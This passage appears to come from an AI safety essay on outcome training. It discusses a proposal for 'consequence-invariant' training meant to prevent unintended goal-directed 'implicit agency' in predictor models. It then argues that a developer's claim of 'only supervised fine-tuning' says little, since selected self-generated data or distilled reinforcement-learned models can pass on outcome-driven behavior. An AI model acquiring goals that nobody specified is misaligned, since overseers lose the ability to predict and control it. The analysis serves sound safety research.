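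In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that would exclude both deliberate filtering and this accidental kind. They want to build a system that predicts the world without trying to influence it, and they worry that training on outcomes produces "implicit agency", goal-directed behavior that nobody specified. They therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it may not reward, rank or select versions of the model because of what happens when people use its outputs. This excludes even choosing between saved copies of a model by how well they did in use.

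The proposal allows later models to learn what happened after an earlier one made a prediction. But the new data would record that a particular source made a particular statement, and the model would have to explain that fact, whereas in iterative deployment the next model learns to imitate the published text. The difference lies in how the model uses the data, so describing the training without the word "reward" wouldn't make it consequence-invariant.

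### What "only supervised fine-tuning" tells an outsider

A developer's statement that it used only supervised fine-tuning is very weak evidence that a system was not trained on outcomes. The statement describes the loss, but not where the data came from or why those examples are in the dataset. A developer could truthfully make it after five rounds of sampling, testing and filtering.

The statement does rule out an explicit failure penalty on the model in question. In the experiments so far, models trained without one tended to lose variety, and in *e3* they made fewer attempts before stopping, so the statement might slightly lower one's estimate of how persistent the model is. But it doesn't rule out a penalty earlier in the model's history, because the training data could come from another model that had gone through reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of DeepSeek's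 R1, for example, passes on behavior that R1 learned from outcomes.

Four further facts would be much more informative: who or what generated the examples, how the developer chose which to keep, how many times the process was repeated, and whether the prompts changed between sampling and training. The claim that the system isn't outcome-trained is fairly strong if people wrote the examples and nobody selected them by results. If the model wrote them and the developer kept those that passed a test suite, an outsider should treat the system as outcome-trained.
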